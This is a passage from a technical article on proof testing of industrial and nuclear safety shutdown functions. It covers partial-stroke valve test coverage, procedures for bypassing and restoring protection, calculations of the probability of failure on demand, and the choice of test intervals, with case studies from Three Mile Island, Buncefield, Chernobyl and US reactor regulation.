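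That method was a fuzzy inference system, which sorts numbers into overlapping categories such as "low" and "very high" and combines them with if-then rules. Kriescher compared it with ordinary failure-mode analysis. The two differed by up to 3 per cent for a full stroke and up to 22 per cent for a partial stroke. The 22 per cent came from a synthetic dataset, made by halving every failure rate in another dataset. Coverage is a ratio, so halving all the rates cannot change it. The largest disagreement therefore arose on data with no new information about how valves fail. Kriescher calls these partial-stroke results overly optimistic, since some came within 1 per cent of the result for a full stroke. Both methods also start from the same component data, so even close agreement would not show that the coverage is right.

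The component data also vary widely, with the seven original datasets giving rates from 1 to 220 failures per billion hours (FIT) for one part of the solenoid. But estimates of full-stroke coverage differed by at most 16 per cent, because an error that raises all the rates together cancels out. Kriescher found published values from 35 to 90 per cent for a full stroke, although some of the lower ones assumed a strict leakage requirement. In *A Novel Approach to Estimating Proof Test Coverage for Emergency Shutdown Valves*, Kriescher, Thomas and colleagues (2025) describe published coverage estimates as mostly based on opinion and only moderately consistent.

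Some engineers start from a rule of thumb for coverage. Kenexis, a process safety consultancy, suggests 70 per cent for a partial stroke in typical service, 80 per cent with very clean fluids and 60 per cent with fluids that corrode the valve or leave deposits. It argues that a manufacturer cannot publish one coverage figure for a valve, because the fluid and surroundings affect how the valve fails. exida, which publishes a handbook of equipment failure rates, gives figures that imply coverage of only 44 per cent for a common ball valve.

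Plants could use field records to settle some of these differences, but they have to count failures carefully. Brissaud and colleagues illustrate this with their oxygen sensors, which had three partial tests and one full test a year. The partial tests revealed 16 failures and the full tests 35. Dividing 16 by the total of 51 gives 31 per cent, which is too low because the full test at the end of the year also picks up failures from the last three months that another partial test would have found. Since the three partial tests cover only nine months out of twelve, Brissaud and colleagues multiply by 12/9 and obtain 42 per cent. For valves like the one in HSE's example, a plant would need about 3,200 valve-years of service to collect 51 dangerous failures.

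The next table shows the example valve's PFD recalculated for five of these estimates, with the total failure rate kept at 0.016 a year and a partial stroke every three months. The last column gives the full-test interval at which the PFD would return to 0.032, its value without partial strokes.

| Partial-stroke coverage | PFD with a full test every 4 years | Full-test interval that gives a PFD of 0.032 |
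|---|---|---|
| 36% (Kriescher, lowest result) | 0.021 | 6.1 years |
| 44% (exida) | 0.019 | 6.9 years |
| 56% (HSE) | 0.015 | 8.8 years |
| 70% (Kenexis, typical service) | 0.011 | 12.8 years |
| 80% (Kenexis, very clean service) | 0.008 | 19 years |

Partial strokes help at every value in the table. With a full test every four years, the lowest estimate gives a PFD about 2.7 times as high as the highest estimate does.

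### What remains for the full stroke to find

The formula assumes that a full test reveals every failure partial strokes miss. An ordinary full stroke does not, because it includes no leak test. Riyaz Ali of Emerson goes further and argues that a plant cannot claim 100 per cent coverage for a full stroke unless it also rebuilds the valve with a proper seat.

Partial strokes also lower the coverage of the full stroke that follows. In exida's example, the ball valve has 1,980 FIT of dangerous undetected failures. A full stroke on its own reveals 60 per cent of them, or 1,188 FIT, and leaves 792 FIT hidden. Partial strokes reveal 880 FIT and leave 1,100. The next full stroke still leaves 792 FIT hidden, so it reveals only 308 of the remaining 1,100 FIT, or 28 per cent.

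The full stroke can still detect the same faults as before, but the partial strokes have already found many of them, such as a stuck stem. An engineer who missed this might apply the original 60 per cent to the remaining 1,100 FIT and calculate that the two tests together reveal 78 per cent of all failures, when they reveal 60 per cent.

The 792 FIT that neither test reveals can outweigh everything else. Suppose the plant replaces this valve after 20 years, fully strokes it every four years and partially strokes it every quarter. Adding a third term for the failures that stay hidden until replacement gives

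PFD = 0.001 + 0.005 + 0.069 = 0.076,

where the terms, rounded separately, cover failures found by partial strokes, by full strokes and only at replacement. Without partial strokes, the PFD would be 0.090. The quarterly tests reduce the risk by 16 per cent here, compared with more than half in HSE's example. A leak test or an earlier overhaul would do more for this valve than extra partial strokes.

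### Using partial strokes to delay full tests

Beckman and Moorehead both list longer intervals between full tests among the benefits of partial strokes. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, a plant can either keep its full-test interval and lower the PFD, or lengthen the interval until the PFD returns to its old value. Every year added to the interval reduces the safety gain.

With HSE's coverage of 56 per cent, the plant could extend the interval between full tests of the example valve to 8.8 years and keep the same average PFD. But that interval ranges from 6 to 19 years across the coverage estimates in the table, and the plant may not know which estimate fits its valve. If it assumed 80 per cent coverage and chose an interval of 12 years, it would calculate a PFD of 0.021 and believe that the valve had become safer. If coverage were really 36 per cent, the PFD would be about 0.06, nearly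 double the original value.

The longer interval may also change the failure rate. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that failures to close fully or to seal could become more common if the plant seldom tests for them. They also expect frequent partial strokes to wear out parts such as solenoids, and the extra test equipment to introduce faults of its own. However, fewer full strokes wear the seat less, and regular movement makes the seals less likely to stick. The formula includes none of these effects.

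HSE's rule of thumb is that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. Here, the test interval is the time between full tests. If the pipeline has a dangerous overpressure once in 40 years, the product is 0.1 with a four-year interval and 0.22 with an interval of 8.8 years. The quarterly partial strokes do not reduce this product, because a damaged seat could still go undetected until the valve is needed.

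Kriescher goes further for one dataset, concluding that a plant could double both intervals, from six months to a year for partial strokes and from one year to two for full strokes. In the two-term formula, doubling both intervals doubles the PFD if coverage stays the same. Higher coverage could not make up for this, because even if the yearly partial stroke revealed every dangerous failure, the average PFD would be λ/2, which is higher than under the original schedule. The longer schedule may still meet the plant's required SIL, but the risk would be higher than before. The claim comes from the synthetic dataset on which Kriescher's two methods disagreed most.

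A cautious operator could still use partial strokes to modestly extend the time between full tests, provided that they use a low estimate of coverage and know which failures the full test misses. At 36 per cent coverage, the example valve could be fully tested every six years instead of every four. That may avoid an expensive shutdown, but it cancels the entire calculated safety gain.

### Diagnostic or proof test

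Kenexis treats a partial stroke as a diagnostic, while HSE treats the one in its example as a proof test. The two differ in how long a fault stays hidden. A true diagnostic finds a fault soon after it appears, so the calculation counts only the short time needed to detect and repair it. A proof test finds the fault at the next scheduled date, so with quarterly tests a fault stays hidden for about six weeks on average.

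HSE called the quarterly stroke a proof test because it does not find and correct faults within the very short repair time that the formula assumes. A partial stroke can count as a diagnostic if it runs often enough and the plant responds within the time used in the calculation. Automating the test is not enough, because a positioner that runs it every three months can still leave a fault hidden for that long.

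For the example valve, the label hardly affects the PFD. If the plant found and repaired each detectable fault within 72 hours, those faults would contribute 0.00007 instead of 0.0011. The total would drop only from 0.015 to 0.014, because the failures that a partial stroke can't detect would still contribute 0.014. The label can matter more when engineers decide how much redundancy a function needs, because IEC 61508 gives credit for dangerous failures that diagnostics detect. A plant that claims this credit for a quarterly test could have less redundancy than its valves require.

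Both treatments assume that the plant acts on a failed test. If a partial stroke reveals a seized valve but the repair has to wait two years for the next shutdown, the pipeline remains unprotected until then. The test reduces the risk only if the plant stops early or puts other safeguards in place.

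## Bypassing protection during a test and restoring it afterwards

Many tests on a running plant require disabling the shutdown function, although a partial-stroke test can leave it ready to act. When a technician tests the example pipeline's pressure transmitter by applying pressure above the trip point, the valve closes and the plant trips unless the technician has bypassed the transmitter first. Until someone removes the bypass, rising pressure in the pipeline will not close the valve.

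A technician may bypass protection by turning a key switch, setting a fixed value in the logic unit's software, shutting the small valve between a sensor and the process, or opening a pipe that leads around a shutdown valve. Plants also call bypasses overrides, inhibits or forces. A software bypass can raise an alarm in the control room, but a hand valve in the wrong position may give no sign.

### From the request to the second check

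IEC 61511 contains most of the rules on bypassing protection during tests. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2003) reprints the first edition unchanged, and Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky* quotes the main clauses of the second. Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software, but the clauses don't favour any product.

The first step is to justify the bypass. The second edition says the design should minimise the need to bypass the system while hazards are present, so if a plant stop is due next month, the test can probably wait. If it can't, the plant may keep running during the bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. The matching clause in the first edition told plants only to write down the extra steps a bypass would need. Kenexis recommends treating each bypass as a temporary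 change to the plant, with approval from instrument engineers, operations staff and management.

Before approving the request, someone has to check which other protection is out of service. If the hazard analysis for the transmitter relies on a relief valve to release excess pressure, the analysis no longer applies while that valve is away for repair. Two bypasses can each be acceptable alone but leave the pipeline unprotected when they overlap. A note in the second edition suggests limiting how many bypasses can be active at once. HSE's guide for inspectors of offshore installations calls for a record of every bypass during commissioning and a documented risk assessment for each. It also recommends that crews report overrides at shift handover, in speech and in writing, because a bypass can outlast the shift that applied it.

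The next step is to name a substitute safeguard. According to Kenexis, the best choice is another device that does the same job and is not in bypass. Without one, a person usually has to take over, with instructions that state which measurement to watch, at what value to act and what to do. On the pipeline, an operator could watch a second pressure gauge and close the shutdown valve with a hand switch. The plan should name the operator, because a duty assigned to the whole control room may be done by nobody. The operator must also have enough time to act. If the pipe could burst within 30 seconds, an operator who has to notice the reading, understand it and reach the switch is a poor substitute.

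Even a well-placed operator is less reliable than most shutdown functions. HSE's guidance on control systems says an operator typically has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to take the right action on demand, or 1 in 100 at best, where the designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The better figure only reaches the edge of the SIL 2 band. The operator on the pipeline also depends on the same valve as the automatic function. If the valve is out of action, the operator needs another way to stop the flow, such as switching off the pump.

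Every bypass also needs a time limit. IEC 61511 requires plants to define a maximum but does not specify how long it should be. Kenexis uses the test duration assumed in the PFD calculation, so if the engineers assumed four hours, the bypass may last four hours. Repairs often get 72 hours, a figure that Kenexis traces to the habit of leaving a Friday evening fault until Monday's day shift. The IEC 61511 clause does not cover what happens if the time runs out before the work is finished. The plan should settle this in advance, for instance by requiring the crew to restore the function and finish another day, or to stop the plant, so that a tired crew does not have to decide while the transmitter is disassembled.

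The technician applies the bypass only after that. The second edition calls for protection against unauthorised use, such as key locks or passwords, and lists an indication that a function is bypassed among the information an operator may need. Elliott notes that technicians can pick the wrong device on a panel of key switches, so it is worth checking the label and the control-room display before raising the test pressure.

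The technician then runs the test and records the as-found result. If the test reveals a fault, the four hours allowed for testing do not cover the repair. The crew has to request a new approval, because the substitute protection may be adequate for a few hours but not for a few days.

After the test, the technician releases the test pressure, reopens the valve between the sensor and the pipeline, waits until the transmitter shows the same pressure as another gauge, and only then removes the bypass. If the bypass came off first, the logic unit would treat the test pressure as a real hazard and trip the plant. For a newly commissioned system, the Bureau of Indian Standards' text says that before any hazard is present, the crew must return every bypass to its normal position, set the process isolation valves correctly, and remove all test fluids and software forces. The same steps would suit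 a routine test.

Finally, a second person confirms the restoration. HSE says a proof-test procedure should set out how technicians reinstate sensors and how someone verifies this. It does not insist on a second person, but someone who has just skipped a step is unlikely to notice. The checker should inspect the equipment as well as the signed form, and the operator covering for the bypassed function should continue until this check is complete. IEC 61511 also requires a record of the test with the date, the names of those who did it and the results, for example the as-found and as-left conditions.

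### Testing one channel out of three

If a shutdown system relies on a single pressure transmitter, bypassing it removes all automatic protection against overpressure. Redundant channels avoid this. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from CCPS, an industry body for chemical process safety, recommends redundancy so that a plant can repair one device without disabling the whole safeguard.

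Suppose the pipeline has three transmitters, and the logic closes the valve when any two read too high. While testing one transmitter, a technician can either bypass its channel or set it to "trip". A bypassed channel cannot vote for a shutdown, so both remaining channels must read too high to close the valve. A channel set to "trip" counts as one vote, so either remaining channel can close the valve alone.

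The probability that a given channel has failed dangerously by time t after the last test is about λt. The normal arrangement fails if any two channels have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3(λt)², which averages (λτ)² over the interval. With one channel in bypass, a failure in either of the others is enough, so the probability is 2λt and the average is λτ. With one channel set to trip, both of the others must have failed, so the probability is (λt)² and the average is (λτ)²/3.

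The table uses λτ = 0.02. It also assumes that each channel has a 0.02 chance of giving a false trip signal during an interval, and that nobody corrects a false signal before the interval ends. The last column shows the chance of a spurious trip if the arrangement lasted the whole interval.

| Channel under test | Votes needed from the other channels | PFD | Chance of a spurious trip |
|---|---|---|---|
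| None (all three in service) | Two out of three | (λτ)² = 0.0004 | 3(λτ)² = 0.0012 |
| Bypassed | Two out of two | λτ = 0.02 | (λτ)² = 0.0004 |
| Set to trip | One out of two | (λτ)²/3 = 0.00013 | 2λτ = 0.04 |

Bypassing one channel makes the function 50 times as likely to fail on a demand. Setting the channel to trip instead makes the function safer than usual but raises the chance of a spurious trip about 33-fold. Either is far better than bypassing the whole function, because the function would then fail on every demand.

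These formulas ignore common-cause failures, in which one mistake or condition disables several channels together. In practice, these often matter more than the overlapping independent failures in the table. If only 5 per cent of a channel's dangerous failures affected all three channels, they would add 0.05 × 0.02/2, or 0.0005, which is more than the total of 0.0004 for the normal arrangement.

The risk during a test also depends on when the other channels were last tested. If technicians test all three channels on the same day, the two that remain in service during the first test have both gone a full interval without a test. The chance that one of them has failed is then about 0.04, compared with an average of 0.02. Spreading the three tests across the interval avoids this peak.

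Because a test is short, the two settings differ less than they seem to. Setting a channel to trip for a four-hour test adds a chance of about 0.00007, or one in 14,000, that a random false signal stops the plant. A technician who touches the wrong channel is probably a more likely cause of a stop. Bypassing each of the three channels in turn for four hours a quarter adds about 0.0001 to the average PFD. For a short test, setting the channel to trip seems the better default on a plant that can tolerate an occasional unplanned stop. The case for that setting is weaker during a repair that takes weeks, because a single false signal at any point in that time would shut down the plant.

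Redundancy helps only if the bypass removes a single channel. Kenexis describes forcing as fixing a value in the logic unit's program so that inputs no longer change it. Forcing one transmitter's reading to 50 per cent of its range disables one channel, but forcing the result of the two-out-of-three vote to its normal value disables all three, so no transmitter reading will close the valve. IEC 61511 forbids forcing in the application program or in operating procedures. Kenexis interprets the standard as permitting forcing for maintenance, but if the rest of the system stays in service, the plant must have written procedures and control who has access.

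### Bypass time and forgotten bypasses in the PFD

If a function without redundancy is out of action for b hours at each test, and tests take place every τ hours, the planned bypasses add b/τ to its unavailability. Four hours in a quarter of 2,190 hours gives

4/2,190 = 0.0018.

That is almost a fifth of the 0.01 allowed for a SIL 2 function, and it exceeds the entire allowance for SIL 3. The example valve's PFD of 0.015 under quarterly partial strokes would rise to about 0.017 if each stroke disabled the valve for four hours. Kenexis recommends including this term in the calculation whenever a plant tests while running. Repairs usually add less to the average PFD because they are rare.

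An operator who steps in nine times out of ten would reduce the 0.0018 to about 0.0002, but only while everybody knows that the bypass is on.

A forgotten bypass is worse. Suppose that each test has a probability q of leaving the bypass on until the next test. Out of 1,000 tests, about 1,000q are followed by an interval with no protection at all. The function is therefore out of action for a fraction q of the time, whatever the interval. If the plant tests more often, each forgotten bypass lasts for a shorter time, but there are proportionally more of them. Adding the terms gives

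PFD ≈ λτ/2 + b/τ + q.

The next table applies this to a single channel with 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year, four hours of bypass per test and one forgotten bypass per hundred tests.

| Test interval | Hidden failures | Planned bypass | Forgotten bypass | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0100 | 0.0205 |
| Three months | 0.0025 | 0.0018 | 0.0100 | 0.0143 |

With yearly tests, forgetting to remove one bypass in a hundred adds as much to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as all the hidden hardware failures together. Moving to quarterly tests then lowers the total PFD by only 30 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if nobody ever forgot. More testing cannot bring the PFD below q, the probability that a bypass is forgotten, and every extra test adds planned bypass time. The PFD is therefore lowest at an intermediate test interval.

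Reducing q, the probability that a bypass is left on after a test, helps more. If a second person catches nine out of ten forgotten bypasses, q falls to 0.001 and the quarterly total to 0.0053. That assumes the checker makes mistakes independently of the technician, which is not true if both have learned the same wrong procedure. An alarm after eight hours could reduce the total further. If somebody always responded to it, a forgotten bypass would last eight hours instead of three months, and its contribution to the total would fall from 0.01 to about 0.00004. A bypass that switched itself off might trip the plant if the test pressure were still on the sensor. Elliott says that Schneider's product can block the removal of a bypass when the process is in a potential trip condition.

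This kind of alarm works only for bypasses that the logic unit can detect, so it misses a closed hand valve. It also misses anything people switch off outside the system, such as alerts that staff mute during a drill of an AI shutdown. Even the next test may miss a forgotten bypass, because the technician begins by applying one. The as-found record should therefore include the position of the bypass, and the plant should count how many bypasses it finds already on. That count is also the most direct way to estimate q.

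For the pipeline with one dangerous overpressure in 40 years, the planned quarterly bypasses would coincide with a demand about once in 22,000 years if no operator stood in for the bypassed function. Forgotten bypasses, at a rate of 1 in 100, would coincide with one about once in 4,000 years. Both figures assume that demands are no more frequent during a test than at other times, but a test that disturbs the plant can itself cause a demand.

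### Three Mile Island, Buncefield and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve on each of their two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. According to the American Institute of Physics, eight minutes passed before the operators realised and opened the valves, and the plant's licence did not allow it to run with them closed. Staff had closed them two days earlier to test the emergency pumps. Investigators could not establish whether someone forgot to reopen the valves after the test or whether they were reopened and later closed again by mistake. A second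 person's check after the test would have caught a failure to reopen them, but not a later closure. A check at each shift change could have caught either mistake, unless the valves were closed in the first moments of the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that crews did not systematically check the valves when shifts changed. The eight minutes without emergency feedwater added to the confusion but did not decide the outcome. The core melted mainly because a relief valve stuck open and operators, misreading the plant's condition, cut back the emergency cooling.

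On 11 December 2005, the level gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London stuck while the tank was filling, and an independent high-level switch that should have closed the inlet valves failed to work. More than 250,000 litres overflowed, and the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority, the British regulators who investigated, explains that technicians tested the switch by raising a lever. They then had to return the lever to the horizontal, where a padlock was meant to hold it, because the lower position disabled the switch. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and never fitted it. After the periodic tests, technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it, and the report does not settle which happened on this tank. Confirming the restoration would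 have caught the fault only if the checker had known about the padlock, and nobody on the site did. In terms of the formula, q may have been close to 1. Checking for other failed protection offered a better chance, since the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. The site also lacked an expiry time, as a neighbouring tank had run without a working high-level switch for at least nine months. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal even without a padlock.

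The test at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was meant to show whether a turbine, slowing down after its steam supply stopped, could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. Staff had isolated the emergency core cooling system the previous afternoon, and it stayed isolated when the grid controller asked for the reactor's power to continue and the test slipped by many hours. The operators also disabled a signal that would have tripped the reactor when its second turbine shut down. In a 1986 report that relied on the Soviet account, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, put most of the blame on operators who had broken the rules. In its 1992 revision, the group accepted that the rules allowed staff to disable the turbine signal at low power, concluded that the isolated cooling system had not affected the outcome,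 and gave far more weight to the reactor's design. When the control rods entered the core from their fully raised position, they at first increased the power in its lower part. The group considered this probably decisive but said that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge. An expiry time on the isolation would have forced someone to reconsider it during the delay, though that alone would not have prevented the explosion. The turbine signal might not have saved the reactor either, because it would have inserted the same rods only about half a minute earlier. The first step, a hazard analysis of the whole test before anyone disabled anything, was the most likely to have helped. The planners had treated the test as an electrical matter, and to catch the danger they would have had to check whether the shutdown system itself was safe to use in the state the test would create.

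## Choosing how often to test

Testing a shutdown function more often shortens the time a fault can go undetected. But a test can remove protection for a few hours, trip the plant or wear out the equipment, so beyond a certain point extra tests do more harm than good. Operators can estimate that point with fairly simple arithmetic.

### Hidden faults and bypass time

Suppose the example pipeline has a second pipe that can carry the flow around the shutdown valve. Technicians can then close the valve completely and check it for leaks while the plant runs. The test takes four hours, during which the pipeline has no automatic protection. If b is the length of the bypass, hidden failures and planned bypasses together give

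PFD = λτ/2 + b/τ.

A longer interval increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

λ/2 − b/τ² = 0, so τ = √(2b/λ).

With λ at 0.016 a year and b at four hours, or 0.000457 years, the best interval is 0.239 years, or about 87 days.

| Test interval | Hidden failures | Planned bypass | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.0002 | 0.0238 | 0.0240 |
| One month | 0.0007 | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
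| 87 days | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0038 |
| One year | 0.0080 | 0.0005 | 0.0085 |
| Four years | 0.0320 | 0.0001 | 0.0321 |

Weekly tests would leave the pipeline about as exposed as a test every three years.

A rough failure rate is enough for this calculation, because the best interval depends only on the rate's square root. Across the elevenfold range of rates in the databases that Kriescher compared, the best interval only shortens from 247 days to 74. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the PFD by just 25 per cent.

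The best test interval is shorter when an operator can reliably cover for the shutdown system during the bypass. If an operator watches the pressure and has a 90% chance of stopping the pump in time, the four hours of bypass count as only 0.4 hours, and the best interval falls to 28 days.

### Adding the cost of a trip

A test can also stop the plant by accident. To compare that with the harm from hidden faults, the plant has to express both in one unit, such as the cost of an unplanned trip. Let C be the cost of a trip, A the cost of an accident, D the number of demands a year and s the chance that a test causes a trip. The expected cost per year is then

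λτDA/2 + sC/τ,

which is lowest when

τ = √(2sC/(λDA)).

Suppose dangerous overpressure occurs once in ten years (D = 0.1), four times as often as in the earlier examples. An accident costs as much as 100 trips (A = 100, C = 1), and one test in a hundred causes a trip (s = 0.01). Ignoring bypass time, the best interval is 0.354 years, or about 129 days. With these values, a 1 per cent chance of a trip has the same expected cost as 8.8 hours without protection, so including the four hours of bypass lengthens the best interval to 156 days.

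The same formula helps explain why plants seldom run tests that require a shutdown. If every test stops the plant, s is 1 and the best interval becomes 3.5 years, close to the four years in HSE's example.

A is the most contentious input because it puts a price on injuries and deaths. If an accident cost as much as 10,000 trips, the best interval with bypass time included would be 88 days, almost exactly the same as if trips cost nothing. So for a severe hazard, time without protection can be a good reason to test less often, but an occasional trip is a poor one.

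Both formulas assume that tests find every fault. If tests find only 70 per cent of faults, the best interval from the bypass formula rises from 87 days to 104. Both formulas also leave out forgotten bypasses, which do not change the best interval but can easily add more than the 0.0038 in the table. Wear from testing favours a longer interval, but estimating its effect requires data on how the equipment ages.

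### Trips and wear in US reactors

US nuclear plants provide some of the best evidence that testing can be too frequent. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992) compares the risk from the faults a test detects with the risk the test causes. Brookhaven National Laboratory did the work for the NRC when critics were describing the required testing as "too much too often".

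Kim and colleagues' examples included the main steam isolation valves of boiling water reactors, which close the steam lines to keep radioactive coolant inside the containment. Plants normally tested these valves every three months. In 1985, 30 such reactors had 197 unplanned events at more than 25 per cent of full power, and tests of these valves caused three of those events. The researchers estimated that each test had a 6.7 per cent chance of causing a trip, compared with 0.17 per cent for each weekly test of the system that stops a turbine from spinning too fast.

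A reactor trip is usually harmless, but other safety systems must then work, and they might fail. Kim and colleagues used a risk model of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to estimate how often hidden valve failures and test-caused trips would each lead to core damage. With quarterly tests, the estimates were 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year for hidden failures and 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for trips. The two were equal at an interval of 54 days, and with more frequent tests the trips added more risk. The total risk is also lowest at 54 days, because the calculation has the same form as the one for the pipeline, with the probability of core damage in place of cost.

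At least one plant, Quad Cities 2 in Illinois, was testing these valves every two weeks. By the study's figures, testing that often carried about 1.8 times the total risk of quarterly testing. Testing every 150 days would have carried 38 per cent more total risk than quarterly testing, an increase Kim and colleagues considered marginal. They advised against more than doubling an interval, since staff who rarely perform a test are more likely to make mistakes.

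The figure of 54 days depends on only three trips and on how one counts them. The study combined the share of events that tests had caused with the risk model's event frequency, which was more than twice the frequency at the 30 plants. Dividing the three trips by about 120 quarterly tests instead gives a 2.5 per cent chance of a trip per test, which lowers the break-even interval to 33 days. Fortnightly testing looks too frequent on either figure, but monthly testing would be close to break-even on the 33-day figure.

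The study examined wear in emergency diesel generators, which wear with repeated starts. In its model, every test slightly increases the chance of a later failure until the next overhaul. With monthly tests, hidden faults made a generator unavailable about 0.7 per cent of the time on average, and each test added roughly 0.01 percentage points of risk through wear. After 61 tests, or about five years, the accumulated risk from wear equalled the risk from hidden faults. With quarterly tests, this took 111 tests, or about 28 years.

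Under the quarterly schedule, the total risk was about three times as high as under the monthly one at the point where the risk from wear equalled the risk from hidden faults, because faults stayed hidden longer and the generator had gone 28 years without an overhaul. Kim and colleagues took their wear figures from several earlier studies and recommended using data from the specific generator where possible.

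The NRC also reviewed the tests that plants had to perform while running. In *Line-Item Technical Specifications Improvements to Reduce Surveillance Requirements for Testing* (1993), it told plants that less testing could improve safety and reduce wear. But it found that most of the tests were important and that only a small fraction of the intervals needed lengthening.

### Intervals set by law and by calculation

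Some regulators set test intervals by law. US federal rules for offshore oil and gas require operators to test surface safety valves on wells every calendar month, with no more than six weeks between tests, and to check for both movement and leaks. This interval is much shorter than the 87 days calculated for the pipeline valve, but closing a well's valve stops only that well and leaves it in a safe state. Without a bypass, a valve with the example's failure rate would have a PFD of about 0.0007 if tested monthly.

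An inspector can easily check whether an operator has tested at a fixed interval, and the operator cannot avoid a test by assuming a low failure rate. But the interval is the same for a reliable valve in clean service as for a poor one in corrosive fluid.

Process plants usually start from the safety integrity level that a function needs. The longest interval that keeps the PFD below a target P is 2P/λ, or 1.25 years for the example valve at the upper limit for SIL 2. In an example from Green and Bell, a function with a failure rate of 0.014 a year has a PFD of 0.007 with yearly tests, which meets SIL 2, but 0.014 with tests every two years, which meets only SIL 1. This method gives the longest permissible interval, so a plant that uses it alone may miss cheap improvements in safety.

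US reactors have moved from fixed test intervals towards calculated ones. The NRC issues each plant with technical specifications, legally binding rules that include test intervals ranging from hours to ten years. In 2007 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, published a method for changing these intervals, and in 2009 the NRC issued a model application for plants that wanted to control their own intervals. Nguyen and Kitzmiller (2016), who work for Westinghouse, describe the process in *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*. Once the NRC approves a plant's application, the plant can use the method to change an interval without further approval, but it cannot change how it performs the test.

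The plant's engineers use a risk model to calculate how much a longer interval would raise the frequency of core damage and of a large, early release of radioactivity. The limits are an increase of 10⁻⁶ a year for core damage and 10⁻⁷ a year for a large, early release. The engineers then repeat the calculation with the equipment's failure probability tripled, in case the original figure was too optimistic, and a panel reviews the results. After the change, the plant monitors the equipment. The NEI (2007) method also includes periodic reassessments, when the panel can adjust the interval again.

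One of Nguyen and Kitzmiller's examples is the reactor trip breaker, the type of device that failed at Salem. They used a model of a representative plant to calculate the effect of testing it every six months instead of every two. They tripled the failure probability, because faults would stay hidden three times as long, and cut the breaker's time out of service for testing to a third. The calculated frequency of core damage rose by 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is within the limit. As a check, they tripled the failure probability again, and the increase was 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, almost twice the limit. They still considered the longer interval acceptable, citing safety margins, operating experience and the breakers' surroundings.

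The method permits this because the limit strictly applies only to the original calculation. In another example, for containment airlock doors, the check gave an increase in large early releases of 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year. Nguyen and Kitzmiller say this met the criterion, although the limit they give for that type of analysis is 10⁻⁸. If a change can fail the check and still go ahead, the check is weak protection against an optimistic failure rate. However, the breaker calculation did not count any test-caused trips that the longer interval would avoid, so the real increase in risk may be smaller than the one they calculated.

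Plants with good test results can also be allowed to test less often. According to EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, a 1995 rule let reactors with an acceptable record on containment leak tests do one every ten years instead of three. EPRI later argued that an interval of 15 years would add little risk. The industry has continued to push for flexibility. *Expand the Applicability of the Surveillance Frequency Control Program (SFCP)* (2022), a proposal from TSTF, a task force of reactor owners, lists its benefit as "Allows Less Stringent Testing".

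### Staggered tests

Spreading the tests of redundant channels over the interval lowers both the average and the peak PFD without adding tests. The pipeline has three pressure transmitters, of which two must work. Technicians could test a different one every four months instead of all three on the same day each year.

For two channels tested d years apart, the average chance that both have failed is

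λ²(τ²/3 − d(τ − d)/2).

Testing all three transmitters together makes d zero for each of the three pairs, so the total is (λτ)², as before. Spacing the tests a third of an interval apart reduces each pair's contribution to 2(λτ)²/9 and the total to two thirds of (λτ)². The results below use the earlier value of 0.02 for λτ.

| | All tested together | Tested a third of an interval apart |
|---|---|---|
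| Average PFD from independent failures | 0.0004 | 0.00027 |
| Highest value, just before a test | 0.0012 | 0.0005 |
| Average PFD from common-cause failures | 0.0005 | 0.00017 |

The last row uses the earlier assumption that 5 per cent of a channel's dangerous failures affect all three. Staggering the tests reduces this contribution the most, because a test of any channel can reveal the shared fault and the wait for the next test is a third as long. This works only if technicians check the other two channels immediately whenever one fails a test. Staggering also makes a technician less likely to repeat a mistake on all three channels in one day, especially if different people do the tests.

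Spacing tests unevenly can also help. In the system of six oxygen sensors that Brissaud and colleagues studied, partial tests miss some failures, which build up until the yearly full test, so the system is weakest late in the year. They moved the three partial tests from months 3, 6 and 9 to months 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1, which lowered the average PFD by about 10 per cent and its peak by more than 25 per cent. This works because the sensors are redundant, whereas even spacing is best for a single valve with a constant failure rate.

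### Planned outages and real trips

Full tests cost much less during planned outages. Green and Bell calculate that a test requiring its own shutdown would cost £137,550, including £136,000 for eight hours of lost production. The same test would cost about £1,550 during an outage planned for other work, if it did not lengthen the outage. A plant can combine this with staggering by testing its valves during outages and its transmitters at different times while it is running.

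Postponing an outage also postpones any test tied to it. If a plant delays a four-yearly outage by one year, the example valve's average PFD over that interval rises from 0.032 to 0.040. Managers should know this before they approve the delay. They may be able to offset some of the increase with partial strokes or an extra leak test.

An unplanned trip can also provide useful evidence, because the valve closes against real process pressure. The plant should count the trip as a test only if it recorded everything the planned test would have measured. For a complete test of the pipeline function, those records would need to show which transmitters detected the rise and at what pressure, when the logic unit cut the current, how long the valve took to close and whether it leaked. A trip caused by a broken cable might count as a test of the valve's movement, but it provides no evidence about the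 transmitters or the trip setting. The outcome alone can also mislead, as it did at Salem on 22 February 1983, when the reactor shut down only because an operator had pressed the manual switch.

Random trips are also a poor replacement for regular tests. If a valve closes at random once a year on average, then at any given moment the average time since its last closure is a year. With evenly spaced yearly tests, that average is six months. Even if every trip provided complete data, the example valve's PFD would be 0.016 with random trips alone, twice its value under a regular yearly schedule. A plant that counts successful trips as tests but doesn't record unsuccessful ones as failures will underestimate the failure rate.

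### Changing the interval after the results

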